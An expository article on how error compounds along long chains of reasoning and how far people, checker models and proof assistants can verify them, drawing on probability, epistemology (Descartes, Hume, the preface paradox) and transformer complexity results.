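# How far chains of derived beliefs can be checked, by people and by language models

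## What a chain of derived beliefs is, and what it means to check one

A derived belief is one that somebody holds because it follows, or seems to follow, from something else they believe. Many derived beliefs rest on other derived beliefs, so a long line of inferences, called a chain, can separate a conclusion from the original observations or assumptions. Proofs, audits and engineering calculations contain chains, and so does much of what language models (programs trained on text to produce text) now write.

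For example, a reader wants to calculate how much money a treatment saved a hospital. According to the trial report, 200 patients enrolled, 40% of them received the treatment, a quarter of those responded, and each response saved the hospital 50 pounds. The reader misreads 40% as 60% but does all the later arithmetic correctly.

| Step | Correct figure | Reader's figure | Valid? | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
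| 1. Share receiving treatment | 40% | 60% | no | no |
| 2. Patients receiving treatment | 80 | 120 | yes | no |
| 3. Patients responding | 20 | 30 | yes | no |
| 4. Pounds saved | 1,000 | 1,500 | yes | no |

The report's four figures are base claims, statements that the chain starts from and does not argue for. Everything in the reader's column is a derived claim, inferred from base claims or from earlier derived claims. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two terms and takes the base claims as given, leaving their truth to outside checks. If the report's enrolment figure were wrong, the saving would be wrong even if every inference were valid.

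A step is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not those premises are true. It is sound when it is valid and each premise is either a base claim or itself sound. Only step 1 is invalid, since "60%" does not follow from "40%". You et al. classify miscopied figures separately, as "ungrounded" steps. Steps 2 to 4 are propagated errors, meaning unsound claims validly inferred from an earlier mistake.

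A belief reached by unsound reasoning can still be true. If the reader had also taken the response rate to be a sixth, the two mistakes would have cancelled out, because a sixth of 120 is 20, which gives the correct saving of 1,000 pounds. Language models often reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) cite a benchmark on which the rate of invalid reasoning with a correct answer reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics problems.

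Outside mathematics, validity is often a matter of degree. You et al. give the example of Sarah, who puts on running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk as the sun sets. It is perhaps 85% likely that she is going for an evening run, but this doesn't strictly follow.

Different rules for marking reasoning step by step give different counts of the mistakes in the patient chain. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, would count one "native error" and three "accumulation errors", their term for propagated errors. Under the annotation rules of *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, all four steps are incorrect, because each of the last three uses the false figure to move the argument forward. A step that only restated the figure would be marked correct. The labels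 in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) mark only the position of the first error, on the ground that "correct" can become ambiguous after it. A published share of wrong steps is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

People's chains have the same faults. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examines 39 steps from human-written derivations that did not follow from their premises after software translated them into formal logic. In 21 of them, the writer had reasoned wrongly, for instance by leaving out a required condition or building on an earlier invalid step. The translation was at fault in 11 and the dataset's annotations in 7, so nearly half of the failures came from the checking process. These counts don't show how often people reason wrongly, because all 39 steps had already failed the check.

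Depth is the number of inferences on the longest path from a base claim to the conclusion, which is four here. Length is the total amount of reasoning to read, measured in steps, words or lines. If the reader also worked out the average age, the share of women and thirty other figures directly from the report, the write-up would gain 32 lines but the depth would stay at four. Mukherjee and colleagues show this difference by linking each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. The links turn a list of sentences into a branching graph, and a checker can judge one step from a few earlier sentences.

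Both counts depend on how the text is divided into steps. The reader could have written 200 × 0.6 × 0.25 × 50 = 1,500 on one line, and You et al. let a single claim be anything from one short statement to an entire theorem. Step counts are therefore not comparable between studies that divide their texts differently.

### Chains written by language models

A large language model learns from large amounts of text to do tasks such as answering questions, translating and writing. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes them one at a time, computing each from those before it. An English token averages roughly three quarters of a word, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning fill about fifteen printed pages.

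A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a critique of the field's vocabulary, describes it more plainly as text that the model generates before the text that answers the question. A model can also make an inference internally without putting it into words, and nobody can check this unwritten step by reading the chain.

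Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought before answering. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then defended that answer line by line. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle. It correctly settled on the coffee bean, although at one point it called the pencil and the candle a good fit because height and drowning have little to do with either, a reason that if anything counts against them.

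### Producing, checking and understanding

Producing a chain means finding the steps, while checking one means judging whether a given chain is sound. A checker is any person, model or program that does this. Understanding a chain means knowing why its conclusion holds. Someone with a calculator can confirm every line of the patient example without noticing that the saving is four numbers multiplied together, so that if the share treated is wrong by half, the total is wrong by half too. Anyone who notices this can immediately work out that treating 50% would have saved 1,250 pounds.

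A proof can be verified even if no human can explain it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) expects AI-generated proofs to pile up faster than anyone can verify them, and verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably. In August 2026 the Erdős problems database, a public collection of mathematical problems, already held dozens of AI-generated submissions. A substantial number of these had no expert who had volunteered to vouch for them, and several submitters had said they were unqualified to do so themselves. Tao would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after formal verification. This is a view about what mathematics is for, and an engineer who only needs to know whether the theorem is true could reasonably disagree.

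As for checking, one can test the conclusion directly, go through every step, or trust someone who did.

A direct test checks the conclusion of a chain without examining the steps that led to it. If someone spends a month finding that 89 divides 8,633, one multiplication (89 × 97) confirms it. Running a program also tests it directly, though only on the inputs tried. Developers use such tests in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rewards based only on the final answer as easy to compute where an automatic test exists, but these rewards do not show which step caused a failure. In the patient case, the hospital's accounts might show that the 1,500 pounds is wrong, but the reader would still have to find the misreading.

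Checking every step can locate the fault, provided the checker looks for soundness as well as validity. You et al. give an example in which symbols are derived by fixed rules. One step uses a nonexistent rule to get from AZ to SG, and the next applies a real rule to SG. A checker that judged each step given all the previous steps rejected the first of these but gave the second full marks, because it follows validly from SG. To catch the propagated error, a checker has to discard each claim that fails and judge later steps using only the claims that remain.

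A process reward model automates this kind of checking. It is trained to score each step of a solution rather than only the answer. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* points out, some papers use the name for a model that estimates how likely the solution so far is to end in a right answer. The two scores can differ a lot. If the reader gets the date of the trial wrong, that step is incorrect, but the saving can still come out right.

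A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks steps mechanically. The author writes the proof in a formal language whose rules define which inferences are allowed, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls acceptance by such a kernel a much stronger guarantee of correctness. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes how mathematicians can also break a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and reassemble them with confidence that every piece is correct. Lean has accepted proofs of millions of lines. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches the theorem that people had in mind.

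For most conclusions, most people rely on someone else's checking. A patient trusts a doctor, who trusts what a journal has published. Tao observes that formal verification lets people confirm a proof is correct without relying on its author's reputation and diligence. They still have to trust the proof checker's kernel and whoever compared the formal statement with the informal one.

The length of a chain matters most when nobody can test its conclusion directly. For example, nobody can check a theorem about all whole numbers by trying each one, or observe what a hospital would have saved under a policy it never adopted. In such cases the chain is most of the evidence for the conclusion, and one wrong step can invalidate it. The step error rate is the probability that a step is wrong, given that the earlier ones are right. Even a low rate leaves real doubt about the conclusion if there are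 enough steps.

### Scoring a checker

Suppose a chain has 100 steps, 10 of them wrong. A checker flags 8 steps, and 6 of those are wrong. The 4 wrong steps it passed are missed errors, and the 2 correct steps it flagged are false alarms.

Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of wrong steps that the checker flagged, 6 of 10, or 60%. F1 combines them in a harmonic mean:

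F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. A checker that flagged all 100 steps would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average of those is 55%, but F1 is only 18%. Accuracy is a poor guide when errors are rare. The checker in the earlier example judged 94 of the 100 steps correctly, but one that accepted every step without reading it would have judged 90 correctly.

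The label "F1" covers several different calculations. You et al. report macro-F1, which averages the F1 for finding wrong steps with the F1 for recognising right ones. Right steps are plentiful and easy to recognise, so the checker above, which scores 67% on wrong steps, scores 97% on right ones and has a macro-F1 of 82%. *SCAN* (2025), a paper on training process reward models, scores whole solutions instead. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flawless solutions the checker passes and the share of faulty solutions in which it finds the error. A checker that passes 90% of the flawless solutions and finds the error in 40% of the faulty ones scores 55%, and a checker that passes everything scores zero because it finds no errors.

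## Theory: how doubt adds up along a chain

Suppose that every step in a chain has a step error rate of 1%. The first step is right with probability 0.99. If it is right, the second is also right with probability 0.99, so the chance that both are right is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. Writing e for the step error rate and n for the number of steps,

P(all n steps right) = (1 − e)^n

With e at 1%, the chance that the whole chain is correct is 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 37% for 100. It halves roughly every 69 steps. A lower error rate only slows this decline. At 0.1%, the chance falls to 37% at 1,000 steps instead of 100. For a 1,000-step chain to have a 90% chance of being entirely correct, the reasoner can make no more than about one mistake per 9,500 steps.

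Here n is the number of steps the conclusion depends on, which can differ from both length and depth. In the hospital example, 32 extra lines about age and sex don't make the saving less certain, because it doesn't depend on them. The sum of 100 separately calculated figures has a depth of two but depends on 101 steps.

The chance of at least one error is never more than n × e, so a chain of up to d/e steps keeps that chance within d. If d is 10% and e is 1%, that allows 10 steps. The rule is cautious. With e still at 1% and d raised to 50%, it allows 50 steps, while the exact formula allows 68. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis on the limits of language models, derives the same formula for chains of thought but gives d/e as the maximum number of steps, when it is actually a lower bound on that maximum. Guo's worked figures are correct. At a 5% error rate, the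 chance of at least one mistake is 23% after five steps and 64% after twenty.

If the base claims are true, the chance that the conclusion is true is at least (1 − e)^n. The real chance may be a good deal higher, because two mistakes can cancel out and a reasoner can notice a slip and go back to fix it.

### When errors come in clusters

Textbook versions of the formula assume that errors are independent. That assumption is unnecessary here because the step error rate is defined as conditional on the earlier steps being right, so the multiplication is exact as long as the rate is e at every step. Independence matters when the measured rate is the share of wrong steps at each position across many chains, regardless of whether the earlier steps were right.

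Suppose a hundred people each write a 50-step chain, and exactly one person makes an error at each step. That makes 50 errors, or 1% of all steps. If 50 different people made them, 50 of the chains are entirely correct, but if one person made them all, 99 are. If the errors were independent, about 61% of chains would be correct. For chains of n steps with an error rate of e at each step, the share of correct chains can be as low as 1 − ne (or zero, once ne passes 1) and as high as 1 − e. At 100 steps and the same 1% error rate, these limits are 0% and 99%, so knowing only the average error rate barely narrows down how many long chains are sound.

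Errors also cluster when some problems are harder than others. Suppose half of all chains concern easy problems and never contain errors, while the other half concern hard problems and have a 2% error rate per step. The average error rate is still 1%, but 57% of 100-step chains are correct, instead of the 37% expected if every chain had a 1% error rate. The error rate among chains that are still correct falls with each step, because more of the remaining chains are easy ones. The constant-hazard model of task success, which some observational studies fit to models' scores, assumes that this rate stays the same.

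### Adding a checker

Now let a checker read each step, catching a share c of the wrong ones and raising false alarms on a share f of the right ones. A step is right and passes with probability (1 − e)(1 − f). It is wrong and passes with probability e(1 − c). If a chain passes only when all its steps do, and the checker's slips are independent from step to step, then

P(wholly right, given that it passed) = [ (1 − e)(1 − f) / ((1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − c)) ]^n

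Here, a step is "wrong" only if it introduces a new mistake. The formula also assumes that the reasoner keeps making new mistakes at the same rate after the checker misses one.

Of 1,000 chains of 100 steps, with an error rate e of 1% per step, about 366 are wholly right. A checker that catches 90% of wrong steps and never flags a right one passes all 366, along with 39 faulty chains, so a chain that passes is right about 90% of the time. If the checker also flags 1% of right steps, it passes only 134 of the 366 right chains, or 37%, and 14 faulty ones. A chain that passes is still right about 90% of the time. False alarms therefore hardly affect how far one can trust a pass, but they make passes rarer as chains grow, at the same exponential rate as errors make right chains rarer.

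The checker can reduce false alarms by re-examining each flagged step and rejecting it only if the second look agrees with the first. If the two looks are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and 99% of correct chains pass. But the checker now catches 81% of wrong steps instead of 90%, and a chain that passes is correct 83% of the time.

Catching 90% of errors has about the same effect as making a tenth as many. Reliability still falls as the chain grows, but more slowly. At 1,000 steps, a chain that has passed this checker is right only 36% of the time. A second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. If every available checker overlooks the same 10% of mistakes, using ten checkers still misses that 10%.

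### Voting on each step

Another way to lower the error rate is to attempt every step three times and keep the majority answer. The vote can go wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong, which for independent attempts has probability

3e²(1 − e) + e³

At e = 1%, voting among three attempts cuts the step error rate to about 0.03%, which raises the chance that a 100-step chain is entirely correct from 37% to 97%. Five attempts cut the step error rate to about 0.001%. Under Guo's bounds, with a 5% step error rate, the longest chain that keeps total error under 10% grows from 2 steps to about 13 with three attempts and about 80 with five. Researchers have used this kind of voting to get a language model through a million-step task.

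The table shows the chance that a chain is entirely correct when e is 1%. The third column shows the range for that chance if we know nothing about how errors cluster. The checker catches 90% of wrong steps and mistakenly flags 1% of correct ones.

| Steps | Independent errors | Errors clustered in any way | After passing the checker | With three votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90–99% | 99% | 99.7% |
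| 50 | 61% | 50–99% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 0–99% | 90% | 97% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0–99% | 60% | 86% |

It matters that the vote comes at each step. Someone who writes out three whole 100-step chains and votes only on the final answers starts from attempts that are each right 37% of the time, and two or more of the three will be right only 30% of the time. (Voting at the end can still work if the wrong answers all differ from one another, since two right ones then stand out.)

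Shared mistakes can undo most of the gain, and they are likely when the three attempts come from copies of one model or students of one teacher. If a tenth of the errors come from steps that mislead all three attempts in the same way, the vote is wrong 0.12% of the time instead of 0.03%, and the 100-step chain is entirely right 88% of the time. If half of the errors are shared, that figure falls to 60%, and extra votes barely raise it. In Guo's running example, an assistant follows 12 steps of regulation with a 3% error rate per step. Triple voting should cut its total error from 31% to at most 3.2%, but Guo reports a measured figure of about 4.7% and attributes the difference to correlation between the attempts.

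### Descartes on memory and Hume on self-doubt

Philosophers have argued about long chains of inference since at least the seventeenth century, mostly without numbers. In his unfinished *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, Descartes says long chains are risky because they rely on memory. He calls seeing a truth clearly and all at once "intuition". A short inference can be intuitive, but nobody can see a long one at a glance, so its certainty depends on remembering that each link joined the next. In Rule VII, he describes someone who has worked out how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but can't see how A relates to E without remembering all four relations. His remedy is to run through them repeatedly, until the mind passes from first to last so quickly that it leaves hardly anything to memory. In Rule XI, he recommends the same exercise and adds that it makes the thinker better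 at discovering further truths. In Rule XVI, he advises writing things down, so that remembering doesn't take up the thinker's attention.

Descartes warns that the least oversight breaks the chain and destroys the certainty of its conclusion. One wrong step is indeed enough to make a chain unsound, and people can make one even with all the premises in front of them. Rule III overlooks this by saying that a deduction cannot go wrong when a human being performs it, which would leave forgetting and skipping as the only hazards. A chain on paper would then be certain at any length if somebody read it attentively. Because people do make invalid steps, running through the chain again catches one only if the person who made the mistake does not repeat it.

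Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, extends the worry about memory to judgement in general. The rules of a proof are infallible, but people misapply them, so they should trust a proof only as far as their record with such reasoning allows. A mathematician's confidence in a new proof grows with each rereading and with the approval of friends, and is greatest when the learned world applauds. Merchants likewise don't rely on a clerk's long sum alone, but keep accounts whose structure gives them extra security.

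Hume then reasons backwards from long sums to short ones. A long sum is a series of additions of two numbers. If each addition were certain, the total would be too. Nobody thinks the total of a long account is certain, so the single additions can't be either. In the formula, (1 − e)^n can fall below 1 only if e is above zero. Strictly, it follows only that some of the additions are uncertain, and he extends this to all of them by assuming they are alike. Nelson (2024) writes in *Hume's "Of scepticism with regard to reason" and the Degeneration of Knowledge* that the argument is compelling for demonstrations, but that commentators disagree about whether it extends to what people know by intuition.

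Hume then argues, much more radically, that a thinker's estimate of their own reliability is also a fallible judgement, and so is their estimate of that estimate. He holds that each new doubt reduces confidence in the original belief, and that a finite quantity that keeps shrinking forever must fall to zero. This regress does not depend on the length of a chain, so it would eliminate confidence in 2 + 2 = 4 as thoroughly as confidence in a thousand-step proof.

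Hume's regress argument also fails mathematically. If the first doubt removes 1% of a belief, the next 0.1%, the next 0.01% and so on, infinitely many doubts still leave 98.9% of it. Schechter's more basic objection, in *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure* (2013), is that second thoughts needn't lower confidence. Somebody who puts their reliability at 90%, and then admits that the true figure could as easily be 95% as 85%, has no reason to move from 90%. Hume himself didn't expect the regress to persuade anyone. He writes that nature compels people to judge as it compels them to breathe, and that after one or two rounds of self-examination the mind is straining too hard for further doubts to have much effect. He concludes that belief is more a matter of feeling than of thought, which explains why people go on believing without showing that they are entitled to.

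### The preface paradox

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who has good grounds for every statement in her new book. She has found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she says in the preface that this one contains a mistake too. She seems right to believe each statement and also right to believe that at least one of them is false, although these beliefs cannot all be true.

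If the book has 500 statements and each is 99.5% likely to be true, independently of the rest, the chance that all are true is 8%. The author can therefore consistently be 99.5% confident of each statement and 92% confident that at least one is false. The paradox needs only one inference, from the 500 statements to their conjunction ("all of these are true"), so the risk comes entirely from the number of premises rather than the depth of the chain.

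The puzzle arises when she has to turn degrees of confidence into plain beliefs, and the formulas don't settle what she should do then. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, treats joining beliefs together as a "lossy" rule and looks for criteria for when it is reasonable to keep an inconsistent set of beliefs. David Christensen, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Putting Logic in its Place*, holds that logic constrains degrees of confidence, not all-or-nothing belief. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, rejects all of this for knowledge. In his view, knowledge depends on whether one could easily have been wrong, not on how probable the error was, and in extreme cases people know things that are objectively improbable. Anyone who agrees with him can accept every figure in the table and still maintain that careful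 deduction from known premises always yields knowledge.

### Whether careful deduction loses anything

A chain in which each step has only one premise looks safer than the author's book. If P entails Q, then Q is at least as probable as P, so in theory the last conclusion is at least as probable as the first premise, however long the chain is. Many philosophers therefore reject the principle that deduction from several known premises always gives knowledge, but accept it for deduction from one.

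Lasonen-Aarnio (2008), in *Single Premise Deduction and Risk*, argues that the two principles must be accepted or rejected together, because deduction itself carries a risk. In her example, a person believes that in a week they will be about 175.9 cm tall, and infers that their height will then be between 175 and 176 cm. They have taken a hormone that has a 10% chance of making them grow by at least a centimetre, and there is a separate 10% chance that they will make a mistake in the inference. Suppose that knowing something requires being right in at least 90% of the ways things could easily have gone. The premise and the inference each just meet this standard, but both go well in only 81% of cases, so the person knows the premise and deduces competently but doesn't know the conclusion.

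Lasonen-Aarnio adds a version for chains. Someone starts from a mathematical truth and makes many deductions, each with a slight chance of failure, and all of them happen to succeed. They were lucky, because they were likely to end up believing something false, and she thinks this kind of luck is incompatible with knowledge. As a repair, she suggests requiring that the combined risk of premise and deduction stay small, which amounts to setting a limit d and stopping when the chain reaches it.

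Tang (2018), in *In Defence of Single-Premise Closure*, replies that this kind of luck is harmless. In his example, a rival has secretly had a chip implanted in the brain of Beth, an eminent logician. Each time she starts a deduction, the chip has a 90% chance of ruining it. One morning it fails to activate, and she reasons as well as ever. Tang's intuition is that she knows her conclusion. She was lucky to reason well, but an employee who is lucky enough to overhear that he is about to lose his job still knows it. Given that Beth did make a valid inference, her conclusion is at least as likely to be true as her premise.

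Both sides can accept the same arithmetic. In the height example, the chance that everything will go well is 81% before the person begins. Once they have in fact inferred the right interval, the chance that it is correct is 90%, the same as for the premise. The figure (1 − e)^n applies before anyone knows how the steps went. Whether it also affects what a lucky reasoner knows depends on what "knows" means. For someone who has a long chain and can't tell whether its steps went well, (1 − e)^n is still the relevant figure, and Tang's argument is no reason to raise it.

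Schechter's argument concerns justified belief instead of knowledge. He considers a thinker who starts from one well-supported premise and makes an enormous number of simple deductions, all of them correct. Knowing how often people make mistakes, the thinker ought to suspect one somewhere, and so ought not to believe the conclusion. Yet no particular step is to blame. Schechter infers that even a simple, correct deduction can slightly weaken justification, and that these small losses add up. Horowitz objects in *Acta Philosophica* that Lasonen-Aarnio's argument works only if the world is indeterministic. Schechter avoids this objection because he is concerned with the confidence it is rational to have, not objective chance.

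Schechter considers three objections. The first is that self-doubt undermines only the thinker's belief that they are justified, not the conclusion itself. Schechter answers with a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a pilot calculates a heading and then learns that the altitude has probably impaired their reasoning without their noticing. Even if the pilot's mind is clear and the calculation is right, it would be irresponsible to turn the plane without checking. The second objection is that nobody can coherently distrust their own basic rules of inference. Schechter grants that this may be true, but his worry is about misapplying good rules. The third is that if every rule needs supervision, so do the rules for supervising, and reasoning could never begin. He answers that people should check their reasoning only as far as is reasonable given their resources. It follows that how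 much checking a belief needs depends on who holds it, and that a more capable thinker has more checking to do.

Tang grants that the thinker should doubt the conclusion, but he blames memory. He imagines Sue, who deduces B from A, ten years later deduces C from B, and so on for seventy years until she reaches H. She should have little confidence in H, because at each stage she only dimly remembers having established the previous result. Each deduction passes on all the justification its premise had at the time, but some justification is lost between deductions. At one step per second the losses are tiny, but in a long enough chain they accumulate. This is in effect Descartes's diagnosis, and it has the same weakness. A reader with the whole chain on paper can reread any step and should still suspect an error somewhere in ten thousand lines. The pilot's doubt also concerns a calculation finished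 moments ago. Tang replies that it is no longer clear what to say about the case once we imagine a thinker with perfect memory. He claims only that Schechter hasn't ruled out memory as the explanation, which seems right. Both agree that confidence should fall as the chain grows, but the formulas don't show whether it falls during the steps or between them.

### Chains and cables

Mathematicians do trust some very long proofs because, according to Schechter, their confidence rests on more than a single chain of reasoning. Other people check the proofs extensively and compare the results with examples and expert intuition. And when mathematicians think they have proved something, there is usually a proof of it or of something close to it, even if the one on paper has a flaw.

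The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued in *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868) that reasoning should resemble a cable, whose fibres can each be very thin if they are numerous and closely connected, rather than a chain, which can be no stronger than its weakest link. Haack's *From the Chain to the Cable*, a study of Peirce's metaphors, uses the passage as its epigraph. A chain can be much less reliable than its weakest link. If each of 100 links is 99% reliable, the chain holds 99% of the time only if all the failures coincide. If the failures are independent, it holds 37% of the time.

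The arithmetic for cables is much more favourable. If five independent arguments would each establish a conclusion, and each has only a 37% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 90%. Weaker fibres can also add up to a strong case. Five independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely to turn up if the conclusion is true as if it is false, raise even odds to 243 to 1. As with voting, these figures hold only if the fibres are independent. If all five arguments rest on one base claim that is 90% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is sound can't exceed 90%, however many more arguments from that claim are added. Peirce also wanted the fibres to be "intimately connected", and it isn't obvious how to include that in these calculations. Connections help when one argument's intermediate results can expose a mistake in another, but hurt when both arguments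 share the same mistake.

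## Theory: what computation allows a reasoner or a checker to do

A reasoner that never made a mistake could still run out of time or memory. Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. The resulting limits on producing and checking chains of beliefs apply even to this reasoner.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer stores a list of numbers for each token it has read and updates all the lists together, layer by layer. In each layer, a token's list can draw on the lists of earlier tokens, but only as they were after the layer below. A calculation that needs the result of another must therefore happen in a higher layer. A model with 60 layers has 60 rounds of calculation before it must produce a token. A longer input adds lists to update in each round but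 doesn't increase the number of rounds.

Theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of gates that each turn several zeros and ones into one zero or one. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from its input to its output. TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length n, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. These gates can count, so a single gate with a million inputs can compute whether more than half of them are ones.

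Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that everything a transformer can decide in one pass lies in TC0. They replace each part of each layer with a small circuit and stack the circuits, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed depth. They assume that the numbers inside the model have about log n bits for an input of n tokens, or about 20 bits for a million tokens. Chiang (2024) extended the result in *Transformers in Uniform TC0* to precision far beyond anything practical.

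Following long chains of inferences is probably outside TC0. One example is Horn satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a list of facts and if–then rules leads to a contradiction. It is among the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input length. If TC0 is smaller than P, no transformer can solve Horn satisfiability in one pass on all long inputs. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) still listed the question as open in August 2026. The limit also applies only to the worst case, so a model might still answer most long inputs and all short ones correctly.

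For some problems, theorists have a stronger limit that covers typical inputs too. One such problem uses a 20-sided die, which fits into a matching mould in 60 ways. The task is to find the die's final position from its starting position and a list of random rotations. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) report that no circuit of fixed depth does noticeably better than guessing once the list is long enough. This must also assume that TC0 is smaller than P, since otherwise such a circuit could solve the problem. They also trained small transformers on an abstract form of the problem, with lists of up to 128 rotations. Without a written chain, models with two layers kept track of about 8 rotations, models with four layers about 30, and models with eight about 110.

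Those models followed several rotations per layer, which is possible because some chains have shortcuts. Suppose a text lists each employee's boss, and the question is who stands k levels above Ann. In one layer, every employee's entry can find the boss's entry. In the next, it can copy what the boss's entry has just found, which is the boss's boss. Each further layer doubles the distance again. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a version with letters, in which the model takes the last letter of a string, finds its previous occurrence, moves to the letter after that, and repeats this k times. They constructed a transformer that does so in

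⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers,

where the brackets mean rounding down. That is 6 layers for 16 links, 11 for a thousand and 21 for a million. Models that they trained on strings of 100 letters closely matched the formula, with four layers managing up to 4 links, five up to 8 and six up to 16. They also showed that a transformer of moderate width can't do much better, but only if a well-known conjecture about parallel computers is true.

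### What a written chain adds

After a model writes a token, it can make another pass through all its layers and use the intermediate result stored in that token. A chain of T tokens therefore allows T passes in a row. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps as the chain gets longer.

| Length of chain for an input of n tokens | Example with n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
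|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | about 10 | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | Any problem that takes one reading and a fixed amount of memory, such as tracking the die; nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| A fixed power of n, such as n² | 1,000,000 | With all such powers allowed, exactly the problems in P |

The second row comes from later work that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved a slightly looser limit, and could not find any problem that such a short chain would help solve. Short chains don't help because there are so few of them that a circuit can test them all in parallel and find the one the model would have written. For example, ten symbols that are each 0 or 1 can form only 1,024 chains.

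For the last row, they showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, giving the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved, so a computation of a million steps takes a million tokens. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer looks up what the machine wrote the last time it was there.

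These results idealise the transformer slightly, for example by letting it divide its attention equally among the best matches and ignore everything else. They also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. He and colleagues trained four-layer models to write down only every second position of the die, or every fourth, and so on. All of these models stayed at chance, and only those that wrote down every position succeeded. Yet models of the same depth had followed about 30 rotations in a single pass when the training data supplied the correct position after every rotation. Four layers should therefore be enough to skip one position, so the models presumably failed because training did not find suitable weights.

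Theorists know much less about how long a chain has to be. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) lists the few known results. Multiplying, finding a median and deciding whether the number of ones is odd all require a chain whose length is at least proportional to the input's, but only for models whose attention heads each read a single position. Real attention can average over many positions, which lets it count, so these results don't carry over directly. Sanford and colleagues found a similar lower bound for models with a single layer. Unless such a model is very wide, it must write at least k tokens to follow k links, whereas an extra layer would double the number of links it can follow.

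### Finding a proof and checking one

It can be very hard to colour a map of 100 regions with three colours so that no neighbours match, because there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible colourings. Checking a finished colouring is easy, because a flat map of 100 regions has at most 294 pairs of neighbours and the checker looks at each pair once.

NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Formally, a problem is in NP if there is a checking program M, with a polynomial time limit T, such that x is a yes-case exactly when some proof y of length at most T makes M(x, y) accept. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are equal, which would mean that proofs that are quick to check are always quick to find. In 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann that if a machine could find proofs of length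 n in about n or n² steps, mathematicians could leave all their yes-or-no questions to it, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Most theorists expect that P ≠ NP, but no one had proved it as of late November 2026. That month Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes it as a "warmup" for the main problem.

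Another advantage of checking a chain over finding one is that checkers can divide up the steps and check them all at once, because every step's premises are already written down. A reasoner has to produce the steps in order. He et al. apply this to process reward models that score a chain in a single pass. Such a model can check even a very deep chain if each step follows from a few earlier ones by a short calculation. If the author left out a long serial calculation between two lines, the model can't check the second line without redoing that calculation. If the author gives only a conclusion, the model would have to solve the whole problem in one pass.

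Dividing the work of checking a proof saves time, but the total effort still grows in proportion to the proof's length. Reading a sample doesn't help much. If one line of a million-line proof is wrong, a checker who reads 1,000 lines at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

### Testing a proof in a few random places

A checker needs to read only a few bits of a proof if the author first rewrites it in a special format. This is the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), which Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy proved in 1992, building on work by Arora and Safra. The rewritten proof is longer than the original, but only polynomially. The checker chooses which bits to read at random, and the number it reads doesn't depend on the proof's length. A correct proof always passes. If the claim has no proof, anything the author writes will fail at least half the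 time, so twenty independent tests reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to less than one in a million.

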